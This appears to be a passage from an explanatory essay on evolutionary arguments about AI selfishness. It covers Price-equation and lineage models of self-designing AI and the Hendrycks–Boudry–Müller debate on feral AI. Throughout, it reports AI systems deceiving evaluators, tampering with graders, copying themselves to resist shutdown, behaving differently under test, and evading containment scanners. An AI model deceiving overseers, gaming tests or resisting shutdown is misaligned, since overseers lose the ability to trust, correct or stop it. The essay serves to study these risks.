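A well-known argument against fearing AI is that it never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, LeCun adds that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, which leaves intelligence free to serve whatever goals people set. The title of *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026) suggests that people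 still make this argument.

This argument doesn't apply to an AI whose ancestors did go through selection, but that doesn't mean such an AI has a survival instinct. Animals have one because those that tried to stay alive, such as mice that ran from cats, left more offspring. In AmoebaNet's search, a candidate could improve its chances of reproducing only by classifying images well. If a variant had wanted to live, that would not have given it more offspring. *Self-Concern Across Scales* notes that the designers of an evolutionary algorithm choose what counts as fitness, and most choose something unrelated to survival.

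Some researchers have selected programs for survival. Schmidgall and Hays's Space Invaders agents, which spared the last alien, had evolved self-preservation of a sort. But those small networks dealt only with the game, and nothing in their evolution could have led them to resist a researcher switching off the computer. Tierra favored programs that spread, and they evolved to take over one another's processors, but it would be odd to say that a program of 80 instructions wants anything.

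Boudry and Friederich call an AI "selfish" in the ordinary sense only if it understands its own situation and has its continued existence among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Evolution could produce such an AI only if the candidates were capable of having that goal and gained more descendants by acting on it. No evolutionary search described so far meets both requirements. The candidates in Tierra were too simple, and the far more capable agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine gained offspring mainly by fixing bugs.

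Selection can also spread a trait it doesn't reward, as it spread wrong answers in Pilgrim's second market. If agents that guarded against interruption also completed more long tasks, selecting for completed tasks would make such guarding more common. Pilgrim and colleagues knew in advance that brevity and accuracy were linked, and warn that other links may be harder to anticipate. So LeCun's reassurance applies to an evolved AI unless selection rewarded survival or spread, or something that happened to go with either.

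One reason to expect such a link in designed AI too is that a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realise this (*Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI*, 2026). The evidence is hard to interpret. In one test the magazine describes, a chatbot was told to pursue its goal at all costs and told how it might copy itself onto a new server, so it is hard to tell a wish to survive from obedience.

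If Hinton is right, an AI could resist being switched off without having evolved. But its reason would differ from an animal's, because animals try to survive whether or not they have a task to finish. An agent that wants to survive only to finish a task has no reason to resist once the task is done, or if shutting down would help complete it.

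## Mathematical models of AI systems that design their successors

An AI system that designed its own successors would supply the variation that evolution needs, while people might still decide which successors to run. Experiments provide little evidence of where this would lead over many generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, took about two weeks to produce 80 children. Several researchers have therefore built mathematical models, starting from the theory biologists use for the evolution of animals and plants.

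### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

That theory rests on the Price equation, which takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose each offspring has one parent. Parent *i* has trait *z*ᵢ and leaves *w*ᵢ offspring, whose average trait is *z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ. To find the average trait of the new generation, add up the traits of all the offspring and divide by the number of offspring. Written with averages over the parents, this is

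new average = E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) / w̄ = E(*wz*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄

Now subtract the old average, z̄. The covariance of *w* and *z* is by definition E(*wz*) − w̄z̄, so E(*wz*) / w̄ − z̄ is the covariance divided by w̄. That leaves

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄

The derivation uses only the definitions of an average and a covariance, so the equation holds for any such population. It cannot be used to make predictions without values for *w* and Δ*z*.

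In the worked example of a genetic algorithm, the trait *z* of each of the four bit strings is its number of ones, which is also its score. Expected offspring are proportional to the score, so the score can stand in for *w*, and the covariance of *w* and *z* becomes the variance of the scores. The scores are 2, 3, 4 and 1, with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of (0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 2.25) / 4 = 1.25. Selection therefore adds 1.25 / 2.5 = 0.5 to the mean score.

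If each bit flips with probability 0.1, a string with *k* ones loses 0.1*k* of them on average and gains 0.1(5 − *k*), so Δ*z* = 0.5 − 0.2*k*. Mutation improves the worst string, 00100, by 0.3 and harms the best, 01111, by 0.3. But the best string has four times as many offspring as the worst, so mutation lowers the average across all offspring by 0.1.

Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, is the special case in which the trait is fitness itself and there is no mutation:

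change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls. In a very large population of the four strings, the mean would go from 2.5 to 3, then to 3.33, and would approach but never pass 4 as 01111 took over.

With mutation, the theorem no longer holds, and the fittest type can lose. Suppose offspring differ randomly from their parents in two traits. One type sits on a tall, narrow peak, where the best design has a fitness of 10 but small changes ruin it. Another sits on a broad peak with a maximum of 5. If a typical mutation is as large as the narrow peak is wide, the population on the narrow peak multiplies by about 3.8 per generation. If the broad peak is ten times as wide, its population multiplies by about 4.5 and wins. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

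### Programs on an infinite tree

Mutations in DNA are mostly small and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris therefore replaces the fitness landscape with an infinite tree. Each node is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. Evolution in this model moves only outward, so no program appears twice. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, which leaves plenty of room for such a tree.

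Two quantities drive the model. *Q* is the probability that a parent designs a particular successor, and it depends entirely on the parent's code. Fitness, *f*, is the amount of computing resources that people allot to the parent's successors. Together they determine how much of each successor there will be:

amount of successor = *Q* × *f* × amount of parent

For example, if a parent has a fitness of 2 and designs successor A 75% of the time and successor B 25% of the time, one unit of that parent leaves 1.5 units of A and 0.5 units of B.

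A program's own fitness doesn't determine how its descendants will do in the long run. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have 2. After ten generations, the first lineage has grown to 3 units and the second to 512.

Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent. Let *F*₀ be a program's fitness, *F*₁ the mean fitness of its children, *F*₂ that of its grandchildren, and so on. The lineage exponent is the value that

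(*F*₀ × *F*₁ × … × *F*ₛ₋₁)^(1/*s*)

approaches as *s* grows, if it settles down at all. In the example, the exponents are 1 and 2. The formula multiplies because growth compounds, so a bad generation does lasting damage. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 4 and 0.25 has an average fitness above 2 but an exponent of only 1, and one with a steady 1.5 will overtake it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the test results of its whole clade, makes a practical estimate of something similar.

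*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) presents an earlier economic model in which AI systems divide their output between consumer goods and new hardware, which also runs AI. An AI counts as optimally aligned only if it produces goods efficiently and the AI it puts into the new hardware is optimally aligned too. If the AI in the new hardware is not optimally aligned, the misuse of resources can grow with each round of machines.

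A program's lineage exponent can never be higher than its parent's, because the parent's lineage includes the program's. Evolution therefore works by reducing the share of weaker lineages. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and its two equally likely successors have 1.5 and 0.5. Their successors' fitness is 0.25 higher or lower than theirs, the next generation's differs by 0.125, and so on. The better child's descendants can get arbitrarily close to 2, but the worse child's can never exceed 1. The worse child's lineage may last a long time, but its share of the population shrinks toward zero.

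### Why fitness need not rise, and what makes it rise

Fitness doesn't always rise in this model. Suppose the tree has a single branch, on which each program can design only one successor, and the programs' fitnesses are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on toward zero. Fitness can then only fall. In the Price equation, the covariance is zero because all programs present at a given time are identical, so the whole change comes from the Δ*z* term.

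Some AI successors may have to be worse than their predecessors before later ones can be better, as happened in the ancestry of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent.

Harris then adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only exact copies of itself. If there is also an upper limit on fitness, the population's mean fitness converges to the highest value that any program on the tree can reach or approach, and nearly all programs end up close to that value.

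Suppose, for example, that the limit is 10, η is 1%, and a program with a fitness of 9.95 appears. Its locked copies multiply by 9.95 every generation. The unlocked group grows more slowly, multiplying by at most 9.9, because even a program with a fitness of 10 loses 1% of its offspring to the locked group. The same argument works for any fitness close enough to the limit. So the condition that guarantees high fitness also fills the population with programs that have stopped designing anything new.

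Without locking, weaker guarantees are possible. If every program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself, the long-run geometric mean of fitness can't fall below η times the limit. If η is 1% and the limit is 10, the floor is only 0.1, and mean fitness may rise and fall forever.

Removing the limit on fitness causes a different problem. One extremely fit program can outgrow all earlier ones, and if most of its successors are failures, those failures will briefly make up most of the population. This can happen repeatedly, even with locking.

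### Selection for capability and deception

So far, fitness means only the resources people allot to a program, so whether high fitness is good for people depends on how they allot those resources. If a program's expected usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness and cannot fall below some limit, average usefulness converges to its value at the highest fitness. But if a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome can be terrible even when nearly every program is excellent.

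Harris's most worrying result concerns people who allocate resources based partly on their own impressions. Each program now has two features, its real capability and its strategy for deceiving evaluators. Programs pass on the two features independently, and each adds to fitness. Under locking and with a limit on fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum, because total fitness is highest only when both are at their maximum.

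Suppose capability can add at most 10 to a program's fitness, and deception at most 1. A lineage with the most of both multiplies by 11 each generation, while an equally capable honest lineage multiplies by 10. If the two start at the same size, the deceptive lineage is about 117 times as large after 50 generations. This can happen even if no program intends it and the people in charge want only capability.

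The result depends on deception bringing a net benefit on average. If people caught deceivers often enough that deception lost them resources, the same theorem would imply that selection favours honesty. The result also depends on capability and deceptiveness being independent, but a successor might find it hard to be both highly capable and highly deceptive, or its capability might make deception easier.

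Harris suggests setting a limit on fitness and allotting resources by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgment. Programs would then gain nothing by fooling people, but as he acknowledges, they could still gain by fooling the tests, which evolved programs have done many times. Objective tests may also miss the qualities that led people to rely on judgment. The proposal is useful because it removes one source of selection for deception, but it doesn't make the surviving programs safe.

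The model also doesn't allow AIs to communicate, form coalitions or change how they design successors in response to what people or other AIs do. They can't combine two lineages either, the way developers do when they merge models.

### Measuring what a lineage loses by behaving badly

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how quickly AI systems could adapt if they directed their own evolution. Andrew Lo is a financial economist at MIT, and their model resembles the problem of how to divide money among bets.

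All the copies in a lineage face the same choice between two actions. In a fraction *p* of generations, the environment rewards the first action, and in the rest it rewards the second. Copies that took the rewarded action leave *m* offspring each, and the others leave none. If a share *f* of the lineage takes the first action, the lineage multiplies by *mf* or by *m*(1 − *f*), so its average logarithmic growth rate is

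*I*(*f*) = log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = *p*, so that the lineage divides its copies in the same proportions as the environment divides its rewards. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give a counterintuitive example in *Alignment by Socialization*. If *p* is 0.8, a copy that always takes the first action is rewarded 80% of the time, while one that takes it 80% of the time is rewarded only 68% of the time. But a lineage in which every copy always takes the first action dies out the first time the environment rewards the second.

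Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by dividing its copies wrongly its growth regret:

regret = *I*(*p*) − *I*(*f*) = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *p* is 0.8 and the lineage divides its copies evenly, its regret is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19 nats per generation (nats are the units used with natural logarithms). In the long run, the lineage's size relative to the best possible lineage shrinks by about 18% each generation, which leaves it roughly 15% as large after ten generations. Small errors do much less harm, because halving a small error cuts the regret to about a quarter.

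### Three speeds of adaptation

Now suppose the environment changes, so that the best value of *f* moves from *p*_old to *p*_new. A few members of the population already behave in the new best way, and the rest still behave in the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways the population can adapt.

In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the population adapts only as the well-adapted lineage outgrows the badly adapted one. In Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and its offspring inherit the improvement. In agent-directed evolution, the badly adapted lineage first generates *n* variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to a fraction ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before.

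In the numerical example, *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6 and one member in 10,000 is already well adapted. Learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, and a variant can close at most half of it.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate at which regret shrinks | Rate in the example | Generations until 1% of the regret remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.162 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 22 |
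| Agent-directed, one variant | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2*G* | 0.824 | 6.2 |

Here Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, and *G* is the average contribution of the search for variants. Darwinian evolution starts slowly because the well-adapted lineage is rare at first. If that lineage were absent, it would never succeed, since the model has no mutation, but the other two mechanisms would still work.

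Agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian evolution in this model. For Lamarckian evolution to have a higher long-run rate than Darwinian evolution, learning must be effective enough that

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the example, Δ is 0.081, so learning must close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. If learning closed only 5%, Darwinian evolution would have the higher long-run rate. Lamarckian evolution would still reach the 1% mark first, after about 45 generations, because it doesn't depend on a rare lineage spreading first.

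Every additional variant helps, but less than the one before. Testing ten variants instead of one reduces the time in the example from 6.2 generations to 3.9. If variants cost money, the cheapest way for an agent to adapt is to test fewer of them on harder problems, because even the best variant won't achieve much.

The model partly assumes its conclusion that self-directed search is fast, because every variant moves in the right direction and the evaluator never picks the wrong one. Real self-modification is much less reliable: only about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could still edit code. The ranking is best read as what follows if AI systems become good at improving themselves.

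### Faster search toward a wrong target

Lo and Zhao prove that if the evaluator has the wrong target, the agent's lineage approaches it exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one. Testing more variants gets it there sooner. The lineage improves by the evaluator's measure, but its true regret never falls to zero.

Natural selection eventually corrects the population in this model, because the environment still rewards the right behaviour. The well-adapted lineage slowly outgrows the one that followed the evaluator. If the right value is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.5, the well-adapted lineage gains about 0.02 nats per generation. Starting from one member in 10,000, it would need around 460 generations to catch up. A smaller error does less harm but takes much longer to correct, and with a target of 0.55 the lineage would need about 1,800 generations.

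Here selection protects people from a bad evaluator, which is almost the reverse of the usual worry about natural selection among AI systems. It can do so only because survival depends on real results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the same tests guide the edits and decide which agents become parents, so selection has no independent information to correct a mistake in the tests.

Brennan and colleagues apply the same mathematics to agents that must sometimes choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, selection favours agents that always put the task first. If their lineage then moves to an environment that rewards good conduct in 20% of generations, it lasts five generations on average.

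Real companies rarely delete every copy of a model after one mistake, so the extinction is an exaggeration. The first half of the argument is more realistic. During an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 agents had to complete cybersecurity tasks, and they devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Brennan and colleagues note that the evaluation doesn't show how the agents acquired this behaviour.

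They propose letting agents learn from human rewards how often each objective should take priority, a process they call socialization. With enough experience, an agent makes the choices people reward. But later training that rewards only completed tasks can undo this, and agents will learn bad conduct just as effectively in an environment that rewards it.

### When selection favours AI systems that help people

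In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when natural selection would make machines behave this way.

In one model, an "aligned" AI spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on its own replication. If the only effect of helping people is to make society richer, all AI lineages benefit, including those that didn't help, so selection favours the self-directed ones. Selection can favour helping only if people give something back to the systems that helped.

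One way to do so is to rescue them. In each AI generation there is a probability *p* of a shock, such as a fault in shared weights or an energy shortage, that hits every copy in a lineage at once. Afterwards people restore a fraction *s* of the aligned copies and 1 − *s* of the self-directed ones. If people offer no other reward, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

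where *a* is the lineage's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. (A negative result means zero, and a result above one means one.) Helping people works like insurance, which costs something in normal times and pays out after a shock. The second term is insurance that self-directed copies get free because people can't always tell them apart, and the third is what the lineage can do for itself.

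| Accuracy of human targeting (*s*) | Self-restoration relative to human restoration (*a*) | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 24% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0% |

These figures assume that there is a 5% chance of a shock and that helping uses 10% of resources. If people identify the helpful copies only 70% of the time, helpful behaviour won't evolve even in a lineage that can't restore itself at all.

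Both conditions can also weaken. AI systems may get better at restoring themselves, or become so numerous that limited human help matters little. People may stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone else shares the benefits. Even if some helpful behaviour survives, it may not be enough to keep the human population from shrinking. In this model, a lineage that can't restore itself can't drive people extinct, because its own numbers collapse as the human population declines.

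People can also penalise systems that seem self-directed by restricting their replication. In one example, helping uses 10% of a system's resources, faking good behaviour uses 15%, and the evaluator misjudges 10% of systems. Real compliance wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's offspring. If the penalty is smaller, openly self-directed systems win. If it is larger, the fakers win, because in this model the evaluator never catches them but sometimes penalises compliant systems by mistake.

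If human control later ends, alignment that depended on it wears away. Without targeted help, a lineage that always spends 5% of its resources on people shrinks relative to a self-directed one by a factor of about 13 over 50 AI generations. In simulations where people kept giving targeted help, alignment declined much more slowly. After one human generation, the average aligned share was still at least 87%, though it was on course to fall to between 20% and 48%. People could easily mistake such a population for one that will stay aligned.

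The insurance argument assumes that copies in the same lineage choose independently, so that some help people while others look after themselves. Lo and Zhao show that if all the copies act alike in each generation, a mixture of behaviours generally loses its advantage and selection favours one pure behaviour. Copies of a single language model may well act alike in similar situations, so the argument may not hold for them.

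### Who controls reproduction in each model

These models mostly assume steps 1 and 2 of the replication argument, which say that AI systems vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates because of those traits. None of the models tests whether this is true of real AI systems. Their results depend heavily on who or what decides which systems have successors.

| Model | Who controls reproduction | Steps of the replication argument it bears on |
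|---|---|---|
| Harris's tree of programs | People allot computing resources, but each program designs its own successors | Step 4, since selection can favour deception, and step 5, since this can happen against the wishes of people who control the resources |
| Lo and Zhao's three mechanisms | The environment rewards actual results, while the agent chooses how many variants to test and an evaluator picks among them | Step 3, on how fast populations change, and step 5, since behaviour follows the evaluator's target even if the makers intended another |
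| Brennan and colleagues' model of socialization | Whoever sets the rewards, whether people or an automated test | Step 5, since makers' intentions matter only if the rewards reflect them |
| Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI | People, through rescue and penalties, until AI systems can restore and copy themselves | Step 4, since selection can favour helping people under some conditions, and step 5, since alignment can erode after control ends |

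## The dispute over the replication argument

In the mathematical models, selection can favour honest or deceptive AI systems, and helpful or self-directed ones, depending on who decides which systems leave successors. Hendrycks argues that in practice competition will determine this, whatever developers prefer. Boudry and Friederich think people still decide, and that they choose obedient systems.

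### Competition as the selector

Hendrycks claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He starts with a story in which neither claim matters. A company called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm that can learn any task as well as a human. Its researchers are trustworthy and design their AIs to benefit people, and their prices are so low that others have little reason to build a rival. One group's intentions then shape most or all of the world's advanced AI.

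Hendrycks finds this highly improbable because he expects many AIs with many owners. An army, a corporation and a private user will give their agents different goals and different side-constraints (rules an agent must keep while pursuing a goal), which supplies variation. His standard for inheritance is loose enough that even an AI that imitates another AI's behaviour would meet it.

His example of selection outside biology is the web browser. Microsoft made Internet Explorer necessary for certain websites and prevented users from removing it, but it became slow and incompatible with newer sites, and people stopped using it. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022 and replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design had spread into its rival's product. Engineers planned every change to these browsers, but no one could decide which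 design would win.

Hendrycks expects firms and states to select AI agents in much the same way. A company might check everything its advertising agent writes at first, then check less after a year without mistakes. Later it might stop giving detailed instructions and just ask for a new campaign, and eventually let the agent control a bank account and hire and fire people. Each step saves money, so companies that refuse it fall behind, and countries face the same pressure from each other. By then people supervise very little of what the agents do, and the agents that get results are the ones that spread.

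Selecting agents for their results may reward bad conduct. If one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent never to get caught breaking it, the second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit crimes when they are profitable and safe. Hendrycks thinks agents will also spread faster if they seem more useful than they are, or if they gain influence over the people who might replace them. He thinks AI generations could be so short that millions or billions of them could pass within a human lifetime.

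Hendrycks argues that competition already overrides caution, citing how AI has changed since IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Neural networks are much harder to understand, and within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to do dangerous and illegal things. This history does show that developers will give up transparency for better performance. But a system that is hard to understand isn't necessarily selfish, and Deep Blue's transparency didn't make it care about anyone.

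### Why selfish traits should win

Biologists have several explanations for why natural selection sometimes produces animals that help others. Hendrycks argues that none of the mechanisms they describe would make AIs helpful to people.

One explanation is kin selection. Under a rule that the biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, a tendency to help relatives spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*

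where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have an *r* of one half. A bird that gives up one chick so that its sister can raise three more therefore spreads its genes, because ½ × 3 is greater than 1. People carry none of an AI's code, so *r* is zero, and no benefit to people is large enough to justify any cost. AIs are much more closely related to one another, so Hendrycks expects kin selection to make them favour their own kind.

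Another explanation is reciprocity, in which an animal helps others that will return the favour or improve its reputation. An AI about as capable as a human might gain from such exchanges, but people would have little to offer a far more capable one. Hendrycks points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens for the same reason.

Groups of cooperators can also outcompete groups of cheats, but Hendrycks thinks groups of AIs would do better without people once people added nothing. Members of a group can cooperate with each other and still attack outsiders without mercy, as chimpanzees do to other troops. He also does not want to rely on very intelligent AIs becoming moral, because this would protect people only if the AIs discovered moral truths by reasoning, those truths were good for people, and the AIs acted on them.

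### From spreading to indifference

These arguments explain why an AI wouldn't make sacrifices for people who give it nothing in return. But people do give AI systems something in return when they copy the ones they like, so an AI could spread by serving people. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects the systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply and take over.

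Hendrycks's definition of selfishness makes this possibility easy to miss. It covers behaviour that helps an individual's own information to spread, including favouritism toward relatives. A mother who sits up all night with a sick child is selfish in this sense because the child carries her genes, though she is unselfish in the ordinary sense because she cares about the child. An assistant that people copied because it cared about them would be selfish in the same harmless way. Hendrycks argues that the most influential AIs will be selfish and concludes that they "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", but this conclusion doesn't follow from his definition.

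He needs to show that indifferent AIs would spread faster than caring ones. His best argument uses the example of an agent that breaks the law only when it can do so safely. An AI that only pretends to care can likewise behave well while people are watching and cheat when they aren't. Whether it spreads faster than an AI that does care depends on how often people catch it cheating.

Suppose cheating gains an agent 10% more copies each generation, and people withdraw any copy they catch. If *q* is the chance of catching a given copy, the cheats multiply by 1.1 × (1 − *q*) relative to the honest agents, so they outgrow them if *q* is below about 9%. Now suppose people withdraw the whole lineage when they catch one copy, which would be sensible if all the copies share the same weights. With 1,000 copies and a *q* of 0.1%, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63% per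 generation, so a cheat that had spread this widely would probably lose all its copies within a few generations. This works only if people check for cheating and are willing to withdraw a profitable product.

Hendrycks doubts that punishment would be enough. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either, because people with these tendencies restrain themselves when they might get caught. That is true, but the same societies have kept deceit rare enough for strangers to do business.

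His better reply is that people may not stay in charge of the copying. If AIs come to run the development of new AIs, pleasing people will not help an AI produce offspring, and any resources it spends on them will slow its spread. It is therefore much more plausible that the AIs that spread will be indifferent to people if they no longer depend on people to copy them.

### Breeding for helpfulness

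Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses the term for selection of any kind, including breeding, when he shows that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but he relies on what happens to wild animals such as lions when he predicts that the systems will become selfish. In an appendix, he explains that he ignores the distinction between breeding and selection in the wild because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich think it determines whether a population becomes selfish.

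Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. They expect people to weed out systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power. Boudry adds that companies, regulators and customers all push for obedient and helpful systems, to the point of making them sycophantic. Sycophancy is an awkward example for him because it is a trait Hendrycks warns about. Users who reward answers they like may get flattery instead of good advice.

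Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition makes technology dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although early critics predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

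Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from technologies such as nuclear reactors. Regulators can concentrate on a few known ways a reactor can fail, while a general AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for centuries without knowing what a gene was. Breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, but their selection still wasn't blind in the way that favours selfishness.

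Another difference weakens the comparison with airlines. An airline cannot hide a plane crash, and the victims include its customers. If an AI agent cheats on its owner's behalf, the victims may be strangers who never find out, and the owner may be pleased with the results.

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would already have to be selfish to want to do this, so the argument may be circular. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively. But the argument needn't be circular, because the Avida programs that slowed their copying during tests evolved this deceptive behaviour without having any motives. The researcher did eventually stop it.

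Boudry and Friederich concede that if AIs started copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, natural selection of the dangerous kind could begin. If the AIs then competed for computing power and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They quote Domingos's description of Robotic Park, a robot factory surrounded by jungle and a very high wall, where millions of robots fight for control of the factory and the winners print offspring. Boudry and Friederich think it is hard to rule out that someone will set up such a contest on purpose, or that AIs will escape human control by accident.

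So the two sides largely agree about AIs that breed unsupervised. They disagree about whether ordinary market competition would have the same effect.

### The 2026 exchange

The debate resumed on 20 April 2026, when *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper on evolvable AI by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Müller and colleagues agree that breeding differs from selection in an open ecosystem, where they expect selfish replication to produce cheating, parasitism and manipulation. But they think recent work is moving AI toward open-ended evolution. Their examples include agents that reward or deploy themselves and evolutionary searches for better prompts.

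Boudry replied in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette, and condensed the longer version of that essay into a letter to PNAS. The journal published the letter in July with a short answer from Müller and colleagues. Boudry then responded to their answer in *What Does AI Want?*

### Many breeders or none

Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions of an open-weight model spread. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original company selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to get past filters.

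Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate and often unconscious decisions of thousands of people, with no central programme. He thinks many breeders with different aims make it less likely that AIs will all become selfish, just as dogs have developed in many directions. If criminals breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive.

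He is right that selection by many breeders is still breeding, but their aims may have something in common. Suppose half of all developers make 10% more copies of talkative models, and the other half make 10% more copies of terse ones. These preferences cancel out. But if every developer is also 2% more likely to keep a model that is a nuisance to replace, such models will become about seven times as common relative to the others after 100 rounds of copying (1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2).

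The same arithmetic would favour obedience if nearly every developer preferred obedient models, as Boudry expects. Finding out what all developers reward, including by accident, is therefore more important than counting them.

### Selecting for intelligence

Farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect the farmers' ability to control them, such as fur colour or the taste of their milk. Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different because developers breed it for intelligence, and human control over animals depends on people being more intelligent than the animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says in its announcement of the paper that this selection will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

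They think an AI could be dangerous without being intelligent, though greater intelligence would make the problem worse. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have spent decades making them stronger, and they now easily beat the best human players, but they are no harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance or self-preservation would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

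Chess computers show that ability can grow without any such desire, but a chess program gets better only at chess and has no information about the people who run it. An agent selected for programming and long-term planning gets better at things that would also help it escape, whether or not it wants to. It might also resist being switched off only because that would stop it from finishing a task, though Boudry considers this argument weak and speculative. The available evidence better supports Müller and colleagues' claim that selection for intelligence makes AI more able to escape than their claim that it makes AI more likely to try.

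### Imperfect containment

Müller and colleagues expect imperfect attempts to control evolving AI to favour the ability to evade control, just as widespread use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria.

Selection for evasion can be very fast, and it is faster when the scanner is more effective. Suppose a million self-copying agents are loose on the internet, and 100 of them have an inherited trait that hides them from a scanner. Each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary agents and none of the hidden ones, and the population grows back to a million between sweeps. The hidden agents' share rises from 0.01% to about 1% after the first sweep, 50% after the second and 99% after the third. If each sweep removed only half of the ordinary agents, the hidden ones would need 13 or 14 sweeps to reach 50%.

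But the better scanner also leaves fewer agents alive. If people swept three times with it before the population could grow back, about 100 hidden agents and one ordinary agent would remain, and a different method might find those. Imperfect tools can therefore succeed if people use several of them quickly. People did eradicate smallpox, though Boudry notes that it is the only human infectious disease they have eradicated.

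AI might also evade control without any hidden agents at the start. Bacteria have to wait for a useful mutation, but an AI could create the change it needs, as *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the PNAS paper, points out.

Boudry accepts that containment would select for evasion and that feral AI would be hard to eradicate. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never produced a true catastrophe. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that people would have obedient AIs to help them hunt the feral ones.

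The comparison with parasites is only partly reassuring. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies too, but an AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories wouldn't need people to survive. Boudry himself mentions early humans as an exception, because they drove many large animals to extinction. He replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas domesticated AIs would help people. His reply depends on those AIs remaining both loyal and capable enough to win.

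### Judging by behaviour alone

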